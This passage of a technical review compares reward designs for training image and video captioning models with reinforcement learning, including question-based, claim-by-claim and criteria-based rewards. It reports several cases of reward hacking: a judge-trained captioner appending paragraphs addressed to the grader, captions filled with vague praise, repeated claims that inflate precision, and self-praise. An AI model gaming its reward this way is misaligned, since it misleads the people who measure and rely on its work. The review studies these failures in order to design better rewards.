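with α = 0.05. In the formula as printed, correctness thus has 19 times the weight of completeness. The team explains the low α by the rarity of hallucinations. If most statements are true, captions in a group will differ little in correctness, and such small differences would need a large weight to affect the ranking.

The policy was Qwen3-VL-2B. The table shows the effect of each reward used alone, on charts and on OCRBench, a benchmark of text in images. "Answered" is the score on questions answered from the caption, and "correct" is the score for the caption's individual statements.

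| Reward | Charts, answered | Charts, correct | Text, answered | Text, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

Rewarding correctness alone made the captions more accurate but much less informative about text in images, presumably because the policy stopped mentioning text that was hard to read. With both rewards combined, the captions answered the most questions for both kinds of image. Rewarding completeness alone made the captions answer fewer questions about text, which is odd because that reward is given for answering questions. The paper doesn't explain this result.

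Over all nine sets of images, the finished captioner's correctness score was 70.57, up from 70.19. The added reward therefore seems mainly to have prevented a loss of accuracy, and it did little to reduce the errors the model made before training. The policy started from the same model that checks the statements, so the two are likely to misread the same things. This reward also requires a judge again, although the judge now assesses one short statement at a time.

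The choice of question writers also made a difference. When a single model wrote the questions, in the style of CapRL, the average on four benchmarks rose only from 43.25 to 44.07, compared with 45.94 for the full method. The full method also includes the correctness reward, so its higher score can't be credited to the questions alone.

### When the answer key is wrong

A reward based on questions is verifiable only in the sense that a program can compare answers with an answer key. A key written by a model can be wrong, in which case an accurate caption loses reward and a caption that repeats the model's mistake gains it. This error is a bias rather than noise, so drawing more samples doesn't remove it.

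It is hard to say how often this happens with photographs, because nobody has a complete list of the facts. Line charts are easier, since the numbers behind them are available. In *LineupRL*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe charts of time series (measurements taken over time) and adapted CapRL as a baseline. A large vision-language model, qwen-vl-max, wrote 95,329 questions about nearly 10,000 charts. A program then computed the answers from the raw values, with a language model choosing which calculations to run.

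| Result of the check | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The key was right | 27.9% |
| The key needed correction | 21.5% |
| Ambiguous, not computable from the values, or wrong | 50.6% |

Even among the questions with a definite answer, the answer key was wrong 44% of the time. These figures don't apply directly to CapRL, because the charts were hard to read, showing only a bare curve with a few axis labels, and the questions were unfiltered. CapRL's filter would have removed many of the questions with wrong keys, because a second model would often have disagreed with the key. But the filter can't catch a mistake that both models make, and CapRL doesn't report a similar check of its own keys.

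### Clean questions, worse captions

For the baseline, Zhang and colleagues used only questions whose keys had passed the check. During training, the answerer's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 28.7% to 61.9%. By the formula for guessing, this is equivalent to the captions determining the answer to 49% of the questions, up from 5%. But other tests showed that the captions had become worse, and wrong keys can't explain these results because the questions had been checked.

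In one of these tests, a text-only model had to pick which of four candidate series a caption described, so chance is 25%. Another measured entailment, the share of reference descriptions that follow from the caption according to a language model trained to recognise such inferences. The table also shows a captioner trained on a judge's overall score and one trained with the team's own method, LineupRL. All four captioners started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. BEDTime and CaTS-Bench are public benchmarks.

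| Captioner | BEDTime, right series picked | BEDTime, entailment | CaTS-Bench, right series picked | CaTS-Bench, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.0% | 29.6% | 75.1% | 35.2% |
| Trained on questions | 44.8% | 28.6% | 59.9% | 29.9% |
| Trained on a judge's score | 54.4% | 11.8% | 69.4% | 3.3% |
| LineupRL | 70.9% | 40.0% | 88.6% | 61.1% |

Much of the failure came from the questions. Of those that passed the check, 99.4% offered four time intervals as options, and most were about which interval contained the highest or lowest point. The question writer was also prompted not to ask for exact values, because the charts didn't label them. The policy learned to supply only what the questions covered, and in the paper's example its caption mentions 21 positions in time but no values.

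This shows that a policy can more than double its accuracy on the questions while its captions get worse in other ways, even if every answer key is correct. The same may not happen with CapRL on images, because its questions about photographs and documents are far more varied.

The questions didn't clearly beat the judge here either. When the captioning model was trained on the judge's score, 99.9% of its captions ended with a paragraph addressed to the grader, and these paragraphs made up 43.8% of the text. Even so, a separate model trained to reconstruct the series from the caption alone had lower error with these captions than with the question-trained model's captions on all four datasets. The judge had seen the raw values and graded the whole caption, so it could reward information that the questions didn't cover. But the judge-trained model's captions did far worse on entailment.

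### Picking the right chart out of a lineup

LineupRL removes the questions as well. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, reads the caption and four candidate series printed as numbers, and has to identify the one that the caption describes. The program repeats the test with the correct series in each of the four positions. The reward is proportional to the share of correct picks:

R(c) = 2 × (correct picks) / 4

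The answer key can't be wrong, because the correct answer is the series behind the chart the policy captioned. Choosing the other candidates is harder. When the team made them by shuffling, reversing or splicing the correct series, the model picked the right one 72.5% of the time without any caption. CapRL's filter checks for the same kind of leak. The team therefore used real series with a similar mean, spread, minimum and maximum, so that a caption has to describe the shape of the curve to earn the reward.

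When the candidates were real series chosen at random, the task was easier and the policy earned more reward, but the captioner was worse. Entailment averaged 35.4% over the two benchmarks, compared with 50.6% when the candidates were similar. The approximate level of the curve was often enough to distinguish it from random ones, so the policy gained little reward by describing anything else.

The test of picking the right series favours LineupRL because it was trained on that task, even though the two models that did the picking took no part in the training. Entailment and reconstruction are more independent of its training task. LineupRL had the highest entailment of the four captioners and the lowest reconstruction error on all four datasets, although the judge-trained captioner was almost level on one of them.

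Like CapRL, the method can let false claims go unpenalized. It doesn't penalize a false claim unless the claim makes the correct series look less likely than the others, and Zhang's team warns that identifying the correct series doesn't guarantee that every statement is true. The method also needs a capable model to pick the series. When the team used models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, entailment was no better than before training.

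Applying this to photographs would be harder, because a language model can read a list of numbers but not a list of pictures. Earlier captioning research used trained retrieval models to match captions with images. A vision-language model could also do this, but its misreadings would affect the reward.

### Agreement in place of an answer key

*SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to safety, where an image can turn a harmless-looking request into a dangerous one. The policy writes a caption and then answers the user. A text-only model answers the same request from the caption, and a judge decides if the two answers agree on whether the situation is risky. If they do, the caption earns a score for how much it describes. Otherwise it earns nothing. The policy's own answer receives a separate reward based on its usefulness and risk.

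Four models that wrote a caption before answering raised their average score across five safety benchmarks by 3.7 to 19.0 points. The caption reward accounted for only part of this gain. Removing it lowered safety by 2.5 points, compared with 6.5 for removing the answer reward. Agreement between the two answers is also a weak check on what the policy saw, since both can miss the same danger if the caption leaves it out. The judge that scores how much the caption describes isn't given the image either, so an invented detail can receive as much reward as a real one.

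## Does scoring a description claim by claim help?

CapRL's questions and SafeCap's judge can miss invented details because neither compares them with the image. Claim-by-claim scoring, which CCCaption used in its correctness reward, does. A language model splits the caption into claims, a vision-language model checks each claim against the image, and a formula combines the verdicts into a reward. Checking whether an awning is red is easier than rating a whole caption from 0 to 10. The developer can also set how much false claims and omissions lower the reward, whereas an overall score depends on how the judge weighs them.

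The most obvious formula is precision, the share of the caption's claims that are true, but repetition can inflate it. Suppose a caption makes 10 claims and 8 are true, so its precision is 0.80. If it restates the 8 true claims in different words, it makes 18 claims, of which 16 are true, and its precision rises to 0.89 even though both errors remain and the caption contains no new information.

Precision also rewards very short captions, since a caption with one safe claim scores 1.00. Most methods therefore add recall (coverage of a reference caption). But restating a fact doesn't change recall, so the developer still has to merge duplicate claims, count repetitions as errors, or give them less credit.

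### Listing the differences from a reference caption

The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the policy's caption with a reference that Gemini wrote earlier for the same image, instead of splitting up the whole caption. It lists the points on which the two differ, such as the number of chairs or the text on a menu, and checks both versions against the image. It may find that one caption is right, that both are, or that neither is, so the reference helps the judge decide what to check but isn't assumed to be correct. The judge is also told to count repetition as an error, as well as hedging about what the image clearly shows.

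Each error has a severity, which sets its weight. By default a false claim weighs 1.6, a missing or incomplete fact 1.25, and a lapse of style 1. Let E_P be the total weight of the errors in the policy's caption, E_R the total for the reference, and D the number of differences. The paper tests two rewards:

relative reward = 1/2 − (E_P − E_R) / (2 · 1.6 · D)

actor-only reward = 1 − E_P / (1.6 · D)

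Suppose the judge lists four differences. The policy's caption has one false claim and one omission, so E_P is 2.85, and the reference has one false claim, so E_R is 1.6. The relative reward is then 0.40, and the actor-only reward ("actor" is another word for the policy) is 0.55.

The relative reward encourages the policy to add true details that the reference lacks, because the judge can then count each omission against the reference. The actor-only reward ignores the reference's errors, but extra details can still raise it by increasing D. If the caption in the example added four safe details, such as a grey road and a blue sky, and the judge listed each as a difference, the actor-only reward would rise from 0.55 to 0.78 even though both errors remained. Adding safe details works much like restating true claims, and the paper acknowledges that a policy may still learn to repeat them.

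If the judge finds no differences, both rewards take a fixed neutral value, because full reward would favour short or vague captions, which contain little for the judge to mark as different.

A separate penalty discourages hedging. A program counts phrases from a fixed list, such as "possibly", "looks like" and "hard to tell". A caption can use one such phrase per 90 words without penalty. Each extra phrase multiplies the reward by about 0.90, so five extra phrases reduce it to 61%. The penalty roughly halved the rate of hedging but barely changed the number of errors, with hallucinations going from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and omissions from 0.76 to 0.80. The program doesn't look at the image, so once a caption has reached the limit, it penalizes an honest "hard to tell" about a blurred label as much as an evasive one.

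### Better captions, if the formula is right

The relative reward raised the captioner's average F1 on the Capability benchmark from 69.5 to 71.5, while the actor-only reward left it about the same, at 69.3. Training on Gemini's overall scores had lowered the same captioner's average to 67.9 or less. The relative reward helped most with spatial relations (from 57.9 to 64.2) and counting objects (from 44.1 to 49.8), the two skills that the overall scores had harmed most. The captioner scored higher than Gemini on both, and on recognizing scenes, so it had evidently learned to do more than copy Gemini. Gemini's average was still higher, at 75.7.

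On direct questions about images, the relative reward raised the average from 58.2 to 63.5. The actor-only reward reached 60.7, slightly less than the overall score with a reference (61.3). Scoring claim by claim therefore doesn't guarantee a better result than an overall score.

The clearest advantage of scoring claim by claim is control. The next table shows the results of changing the severity weights in the relative reward, before the researchers added the hedging penalty.

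| Weights for style, omission and false claim | Hallucinations per caption | Omissions per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

According to the rule p > 1 − m/h, stating a fact from the reference raises the expected reward if the policy would get it right more than 0%, 22% or 25% of the time under these three settings. The rule predicts the direction of the change but not its size, since the last two thresholds are almost the same. Even so, a developer who wants fewer hallucinations can adjust m/h and see how many more omissions result, which an overall score doesn't allow.

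### How often is the judge right about a claim?

To check Gemini's error counts, three human experts reviewed about 300 of its labels on roughly 100 captions and found 87% of them correct. The experts reviewed only errors that Gemini had reported, so the figure doesn't cover errors it missed. The labels came from the evaluation prompt, which differs from the prompt that produced the rewards.

A second check compared Gemini with GPT-5.2 on 480 captions. The rank correlation between their counts was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for omissions. Omissions are presumably harder to count because the judge has to decide what a good caption should have mentioned, whereas a hallucination appears in the text.

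The two models agreed less about captions written after reinforcement learning:

| Captioner | Correlation for hallucinations | Correlation for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Trained with the relative reward | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Trained with the actor-only reward | 0.46 | 0.29 |

*ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to errors becoming subtler as captions improve. That may be right, but the same drop would appear if the policy had learned to avoid the errors Gemini detects while still making those that only GPT-5.2 detects. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require people to count the errors in captions from before and after training.

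The experiments are good evidence for giving the judge a reference. On the same captions, Gemini found 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 omissions per caption with a reference, but only 0.97 and 0.44 without one. The extra errors were probably not just false alarms, because its agreement with GPT-5.2 was also higher with a reference.

### True claims that say nothing

A claim can be accurate and still not be worth rewarding. Few judges would reject the claim that a contrast "enhances the visual impact" of a photograph, but a policy can write such sentences about any picture.

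BalCapRL, the method of Ye and colleagues, deals with this by counting a claim towards precision only if it is true and refers to something a person could physically point to. "A red door" meets the second condition, while "adds depth" and "inviting the viewer" do not. Claims that fail either condition still count in the denominator, so commentary lowers the score.

When the team removed the pointability rule, the trained captioner scored below the untrained model on all three of the paper's main tests. Given a photograph of three stone blocks, it wrote at length about balance, harmony and the beauty of nature but said little about the blocks. So a policy can hack a claim-based reward much as it hacks an overall score, by finding a kind of sentence that the judge accepts.

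The rule rejects some claims that can be useful to someone who can't see the picture, such as "happy" and "family", which the judge's prompt lists among the claims that fail. The team acknowledges that the rule undervalues reasonable inferences. It relaxed the rule in a metric it built for evaluation, where "the road is wet" passes if the image shows puddles.

BalCapRL's reward has two more parts. One is recall, measured against reference captions written by GPT-5-mini. The other is a language score, which averages the judge's grades for clarity, fluency and coherence. The language score is zero unless the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference. Length is limited in both directions because a policy can raise recall by writing longer captions and precision by writing shorter ones.

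The lower limit on length was essential. The untrained model's captions had an average length of 131. Training with no length limit shortened them to 81, and adding an upper limit of three times the reference length made almost no difference (80). When the team also required at least half the reference length, the average rose to 313. Lowering the upper limit to twice the reference length reduced the average to 203, and the captions did much better when an LLM judge compared them with those of other models.

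### Normalizing each reward separately

BalCapRL computes a separate advantage for each of its three rewards, then adds the advantages with weights. The more obvious procedure is to add the rewards and let GRPO normalize the sum. The table compares the two procedures for four captions, with two rewards of equal weight.

| Caption | Precision | Recall | Advantage from the sum | Sum of separate advantages |
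|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.97 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | +1.41 | +1.34 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.41 | −1.34 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.97 |

Captions A and D both total 1.30, the group's mean, so GRPO on the sum gets no training signal from either, even though A is the most accurate caption and D the least. Recall varies about three times as much as precision here, so it almost entirely determines the ranking. Normalizing the two rewards separately puts them on the same scale, and A's accuracy then counts for more than its low recall.

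When the team normalized the sum of the rewards instead of each reward separately, the captioner ended up worse than the untrained model on all three tests, and its captions shrank to an average length of 96. The weakness of separate normalization is that GRPO's tendency to magnify noise when captions are about equally good now applies to each reward.

### Each method wins on its own kind of test

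Ye and colleagues compared their captioner with CapRL and RubiCap, which Huang's group developed. All three started from the same 3-billion-parameter model. DCScore, the metric from *Painting with Words*, checks a caption's individual statements. In CaptionQA, a language model answers questions from the caption. In CapArena, an LLM judge compares captions in pairs, and a negative score means more losses than wins.

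| Captioner (3 billion parameters) | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| RubiCap | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

CapRL, which rewards captions for answering questions, is far ahead on question answering. BalCapRL, which rewards true statements and good writing, leads on the test that checks statements and on the one where a judge picks the better text. RubiCap leads on none of these tests, but it did best in its own paper, where GPT-4.1 compared captions in pairs. RubiCap's captions beat CapRL's in 62% of those comparisons on one set of images and 59% on another.

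A good score on a test that resembles a method's reward shows that the policy learned to earn that reward, but not that the reward measures the right thing. Based on this table, someone who wants captions to feed into a text-only model could reasonably choose CapRL despite the length of its captions, while someone who wants captions for human readers would not.

BalCapRL is the strongest candidate for a general improvement, since it is the only one of the three that clearly beats the untrained model on every test. Its lead on CapArena probably overstates its advantage somewhat, because the team chose its reward weights for good results. With a precision weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the CapArena score was −12.0. Elsewhere the paper reports −19.0 for what appears to be the same set-up, so differences of a few points on this test mean little.

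CapArena's judge is also surprisingly insensitive to accuracy. Removing the precision reward altogether made the captions less accurate, lowering the DCScore from 52.0 to 41.2, below the untrained model's, but the CapArena score fell only from −12.0 to −13.8.

None of the three rewards had much effect on how well the models perceived images. On ten benchmarks of direct questions about images, the untrained model averaged 72.6, BalCapRL 72.7, CapRL 72.3 and RubiCap 70.7. In one example, the photograph shows a pumpkin with a single triangular eye and a wide smile, but the untrained model described a triangular nose and a small round eye. After training with BalCapRL, the captioner described the lighting and the leaves more fully, but it still described the nose and the round eye, and it didn't mention the mouth.

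### Pass-or-fail criteria for each image

RubiCap first sets criteria for what a good caption of the particular image should get right, then checks the policy's caption against them, instead of splitting the caption into claims and checking each one.

Huang and colleagues first collected captions of each image from five models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini then received the image, the five captions and one from the untrained policy. It accepted a detail as true if at least three of the five models described it, and it looked for accepted details that the policy had missed or got wrong. For each such failure it wrote a pass-or-fail criterion with a weight of 3 (critical), 2 (important) or 1 (minor). For a picture of a cake, for example, one criterion was that the caption identify the inscription "24 CARROT CAKE". The reward is the weight of the criteria a caption passes, divided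 by the total weight:

reward = (sum of the weights of passed criteria) / (sum of all weights)

If a caption passes one critical and one minor criterion and fails an important one, its reward is (3 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 2), or 0.67.

Because the criteria already contain the facts, the judge used during training could be a small language model. It had 7 billion parameters, was not given the image, and only checked whether a caption met a criterion. Repeating a fact doesn't raise a caption's score, since a caption can pass each criterion only once.

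RubiCap's captions beat the untrained model's in 68.6% of comparisons with 3 billion parameters and 70.8% with 7 billion. The best captioners trained on an overall score had won 64.0% and 67.2%. The gain is modest, considering how much more information the criteria carry. Using criteria also kept the smaller models from collapsing into self-praise, which training on the overall score with a reference had caused.

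Using the criteria as a reward rather than as instructions also helped. The team had the untrained model rewrite its own captions to meet all the criteria and then fine-tuned it on the results. This version won 64.0% and 65.8%.

RubiCap raised the CaptionQA score by only 1.1 points in the comparison by Ye and colleagues. The gains were larger when Huang and colleagues limited captions to 100 words, at 9.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 12.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model. RubiCap's criteria cover a limited number of important details, so the policy learns to mention those first and can fit more of them into a short caption.

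The criteria have gaps, however. A correct detail that only two of the five models noticed can't become a criterion, and most models miss small print. A mistake that three models share can become a criterion unless Gemini notices that it doesn't match the image. The team also wrote the criteria only once, from the untrained model's captions, so they don't cover new errors that appear during training. As with CapRL, an invented detail that contradicts no criterion doesn't lower the score.

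The 7-billion-parameter RubiCap captioner doesn't seem to have exploited this much. In a blind comparison, GPT-5.4 ranked its captions against those of the untrained model, two models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and human experts. RubiCap's captions came first most often and received the lowest penalty for hallucination. Human experts recruited by the team also preferred RubiCap to the other captioners in their study, which is better evidence than another model's ranking. The 3-billion-parameter version is less convincing because its DCScore was no higher than the untrained model's.

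### Half credit for details the reference leaves out

Reference captions leave out even more of a video than of an image, since a few seconds can contain dozens of movements. A reward that ignores true details missing from the reference doesn't encourage the policy to mention them, but if it gives them full credit, the policy can raise its score by adding trivial ones. CuRe, the reward in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, is a compromise between these two approaches.

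A large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, sorts a caption's claims into ten categories, such as actions, objects and lighting, and checks each claim against the video. It then matches the true claims with those of a reference caption by Gemini 3 Pro. Each reference claim can match only one claim in the caption. For each category,

precision = (M + 0.5 · U) / C

where C is the number of claims in the caption, M the number of true claims with a match in the reference, and U the number of true claims without one.

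This removes most of the gain from repetition. In the example with 10 claims, suppose all 8 true ones match the reference, so precision starts at 0.80. The 8 restatements get only half credit because their matches are already taken, and precision falls to (8 + 4) / 18, or 0.67. A claim with half credit lowers any average above 0.5, so repeating true claims raises precision only if it was below 0.5.

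Recall also counts unmatched true claims at half credit, but only up to the number of reference claims the caption missed. Suppose the reference makes 10 claims, and the caption covers 6 and adds 20 other true details. Only four of those details count, so recall is (6 + 2) / (10 + 2), or 0.67. Without the cap, all 20 would count, and recall would be (6 + 10) / (10 + 10), or 0.80. When the researchers trained without the cap, the captioner added many correct but redundant details.

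The final reward weights precision at 0.7 and recall at 0.3, and averages over the categories, with actions weighted most heavily. It also subtracts up to 0.2 if the caption contains more than 1.5 times as many claims as the reference.

The researchers trained the same captioner with several rewards, which is close to a direct test of whether claim-by-claim scoring helps. The captioner has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. DREAM-1K compares the events in a caption with those in a reference, and its F1 score combines precision and recall. In VCapsBench, a language model answers questions from the caption, and the last column gives the share of answers that conflict with the video.

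| Reward | DREAM-1K precision | DREAM-1K recall | DREAM-1K F1 | VCapsBench accuracy | VCapsBench inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 | 64.5 | 16.8 |
| Overall score | 36.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 65.2 | 15.7 |
| Plain claim precision and recall | 42.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 | 65.1 | 16.6 |
| CuRe | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 | 67.8 | 13.8 |

Splitting the caption into claims and using plain precision and recall was barely better than an overall score. It gained 1.4 points of F1 on DREAM-1K, but matched the overall score's accuracy on VCapsBench and had more inconsistent answers. Most of CuRe's advantage came with its additional rules, but it adds half credit, the cap and the length penalty all at once, so the experiment doesn't show which matters most. The length penalty may well be important. A captioner trained only on CuRe's version of precision,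 apparently without the penalty, reached a precision of 43.1, compared with 48.2 for the full reward, even though the full reward also rewards recall.

The researchers also tested CuRe's captions as training data, as the CapRL researchers did with theirs. They replaced the captions in three video datasets with CuRe's and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each. The model's average score across six benchmarks was 1.8 to 2.2 points higher than with the original captions. The original captions were the only comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the reward and how much to the captioner's size and prior training.

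### A model still judges every claim

Even with easy questions, the reward still depends on the judge's answers, including any misreading the judge shares with the policy. RubiCap only moves this problem to the models that supply the facts for its criteria.

A stronger judge helps in some cases. Ye and colleagues normally used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. When they replaced it with GPT-5.4, the 7-billion-parameter captioner's CapArena score rose from 28.5 to 41.7 and its CaptionQA score from 79.1 to 81.1, but the 3-billion-parameter captioner didn't clearly improve. Perhaps the smaller captioner was already limited by how well it could perceive images, so better judgments didn't help it.

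Better verdicts also take more compute, and the amounts are hard to compare across papers. The table gives the number of captions each method scores in one pass over its training images or videos.

| Method | Who checks the claims | Captions scored | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClaimDiff-RL* | Gemini 3 Pro | 80,000 | None |
| BalCapRL, 3 billion parameters | GPT-4o-mini | About 720,000 | 37 hours on eight GPUs, without the fees for GPT-4o-mini |
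| RubiCap | A local 7-billion-parameter model | About 200,000 | $628 for writing the criteria |
| CuRe | Qwen3-VL-235B | 64,000 | About 2,000 GPU-hours |

RubiCap's criteria cost about 1.3 cents per image, or 0.3 cents per caption, because all four captions of an image share them. Running the local judge and the three open models that helped caption the images costs extra. CuRe's training took almost two GPU-minutes per caption, including the time spent training the policy. A developer would need to know how much money or compute it takes to score one caption, and neither figure isolates that.

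The omission matters for the comparison with overall scores because a claim-level verdict can run to pages of structured text, while an overall score is a single short answer. For the same money, a developer could average several overall scores or pay for a better judge, but none of these experiments compared the methods at equal cost. Cost also limited the CuRe experiments to one training run per reward, so nobody knows how much the scores in that comparison would change if the runs were repeated.

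## Can a description be rewarded for supporting the right answer?

Claim-by-claim scoring needs a capable model to check every statement against the image. When a description is a step towards solving a problem, the training data already include the correct answer, which allows a test that takes less compute. If a model reaches this answer from the description without the image, the description probably contains the facts needed to solve the problem. CapRL uses much the same test, but its policy writes the caption without being given the questions. A model that describes an image to solve a problem is given the question from the start, which changes what it can learn to write.

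### Reasoning errors fall, perception errors mostly stay

Several teams reward perception separately because training on final answers seems to improve it little. Zhang and colleagues, who developed PEARL, trained a Qwen2.5-VL model with GRPO on final answers and compared its mistakes with the original model's on WeMath, a benchmark of mathematical problems with diagrams. They separated perception errors, such as misreading part of a diagram, from reasoning errors, such as a wrong calculation. Training substantially reduced reasoning errors but left perception errors almost as frequent.

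*Seeing with You* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and found that GRPO reduced perception errors by 7.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sorted the errors and gave each wrong answer a single label, so a solution that misread the diagram and then miscalculated counts only once. These counts also leave out misreadings that still led to the right answer.

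In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the model's perception on 50 problems before and after training on answers. The two versions differed on only six, four in one direction and two in the other, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.69). This is weak evidence that perception stayed the same, because with six differences the test could reach significance only if all six went the same way. More informatively, after training on answers, perception errors caused 78% of the failures the team examined on one benchmark and 76% on another.

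### When training on answers teaches a model to look

Despite this diagnosis, a reward for answers may sometimes improve perception. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, studied when it does. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with every image replaced by a plain gray canvas. Tested with the real images, the model's accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points, from 17.5%. A model trained with the real images gained 23.8 points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on gray canvases produced 78% of the gain from real images. Much of the improvement on a visual benchmark can therefore come from training that provides no visual information.

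Longer training even made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at reading coordinates from plots. After 400 steps on real images with a trainable vision encoder, two runs scored 43.6% and 45.3% on the geometry benchmark. But on a separate test, which asks for the coordinate of a named point in each of two nearly identical plots, the model got both answers right for about 41% of pairs, down from 45.5%.

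The team then changed the questions but kept the same reward. The model now sees a plot of labelled points and has to give, for example, the x-coordinate of the lowest one. The question doesn't name the point, so the model has to find it first. In one plot, the lowest point is K8 at (−1, −1), and in a paired plot K8 has moved to (6, −1), so no fixed answer is right for both. After 100 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on plots more crowded than any in training rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a comparison after 30 steps, training on gray canvases produced essentially none of the gain.

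The vision encoder was frozen in these runs, so the model got better at using visual information it already received. When only a third of the training questions were of the new kind, the model still achieved more than 80% of the gain it got from training on them alone. These results cover simple coordinate plots, and the team hasn't tested the approach on photographs. But they suggest that the diagnosis on WeMath depends on the training questions as well as on the reward.

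In one variation, Ye and colleagues kept the images but added a caption to each prompt, from which the model could work out the answer. The model earned almost the full reward during training but gained only 12.0 points when tested on images alone, compared with 32.3 for training without captions. In describe-then-reason training, the policy has to write the description itself, so it still needs the image for that step. The result is still a warning, because training gives a model less incentive to learn to use the image when it can answer from text.

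### Caption, reason, answer

Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write a caption, then its reasoning, then an answer. The language part of the same model receives the caption and the question without the image, and the caption earns a reward if the resulting answer is right. The total reward is

R = r_a + r_f + 0.1 · r_c

where r_a is 1 for a correct final answer, r_f is 1 for the required format and r_c is 1 for a caption that led to the correct answer. The weight of 0.1 looks small, but because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the caption reward has its full effect whenever a group's outputs are equally good in answer and format.

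In an ablation on four benchmarks, GRPO without captions averaged 53.5. Requiring a caption raised this to 57.4, and rewarding the caption raised it to 59.5, so about two thirds of the gain came from requiring a caption. The benefit of the caption reward also depended on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. With a constant penalty, the full method scored lower on two mathematics benchmarks (60.9 and 19.3) than the version without a caption reward (62.6 and 20.9). It scored higher only when the team gradually reduced the penalty during training.

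*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar test but calculates a separate advantage for each reward. The policy is first given the image and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. It then answers again using only the question and its own description. This avoids hosting a second model, although 20 steps of training took about 13 hours instead of 10.5.

On seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2, compared with 50.7 after training on answers alone and 41.5 before training. To see if the descriptions had improved, the team counted how often the model answered correctly but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't work out the answer from the description. This happened in 9.8% of cases with the extra reward and 10.1% without it. A plain average of the seven benchmarks gives 8.7% for both. It is therefore hard to attribute the gain in accuracy to more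 complete descriptions.

The loss function may explain this. In Li and colleagues' formula, the reward from the second pass changes the probabilities of the tokens written in that pass. The model writes the description in the first pass, where the advantage depends on the final answer. If the code follows the formula, the extra reward mainly teaches the model to reason from text and affects the description only indirectly. The model did improve on text-only problems, scoring 87.6 on a set of school mathematics questions, against 85.5 after training on answers alone.

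### Comparing the solution with a list of visual facts

Perception-R1 checks the content of the solution instead of having a second reader solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve about 2,100 geometry problems and kept the 1,442 solutions with correct answers. A text-only model then extracted the visual facts each solution relied on, such as "GE = 10". The team checked these facts by hand and found 96% accurate. During training, a text-only judge checks whether the policy's response states each fact correctly. The perception reward is the share of facts that pass, and the policy also receives the usual rewards for its answer and format.

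This works like RubiCap's criteria, with facts chosen because a successful solution needed them. A response that misreads the image can no longer earn full reward just because its final answer is right. But as with RubiCap, an invented detail usually doesn't lower the reward. The policy also started to repeat itself, so the team had to add a penalty for repeated phrases.

Across eight benchmarks, the model trained with GRPO on answers averaged 50.6 and Perception-R1 averaged 53.0. With the repetition penalty but without the perception reward, the average was 51.7, so the perception reward accounts for a little over half of the gain. Perception-R1 and the original model differed in perception on 12 of the 50 problems used for the diagnosis, 10 in one direction and 2 in the other (p = 0.04). The team did not test Perception-R1 directly against the model trained on answers, the comparison that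 would isolate the new reward.

The results depended heavily on the judge's ability. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early, and the policy scored lower than the untrained model on two mathematics benchmarks (46.1 against 47.4, and 24.2 against 25.1). Replacing the list of facts with a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model as the reward model also lowered the average score, to 51.0, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

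### An Observer and a Solver

In *Seeing with You*, one model plays two roles. As the Observer it sees the image and the question and writes a caption containing the evidence needed to answer. As the Solver it answers the question using the caption. For each question, the Observer writes four captions, and the Solver answers eight times from each. A caption's reward is

r = (1 − leak) × (share of the Solver's answers that are correct)

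where *leak* is 1 if a separate model, Qwen3-VL-8B, finds that the caption gives away the answer, and 0 otherwise. If six of the eight answers are right, the caption earns 0.75, but a caption with a detected leak earns nothing.

The Solver doesn't receive the image for the first 40 of 200 training steps. After that it does, because some spatial relations are hard to put into words. If it receives the image from the start, it tends to ignore the caption, and all four captions then earn similar rewards. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.6 over eight benchmarks with the delay and 47.2 without it. The original model averaged 42.5, compared with 45.5 after training with GRPO and 47.4 after training with the variant DAPO.

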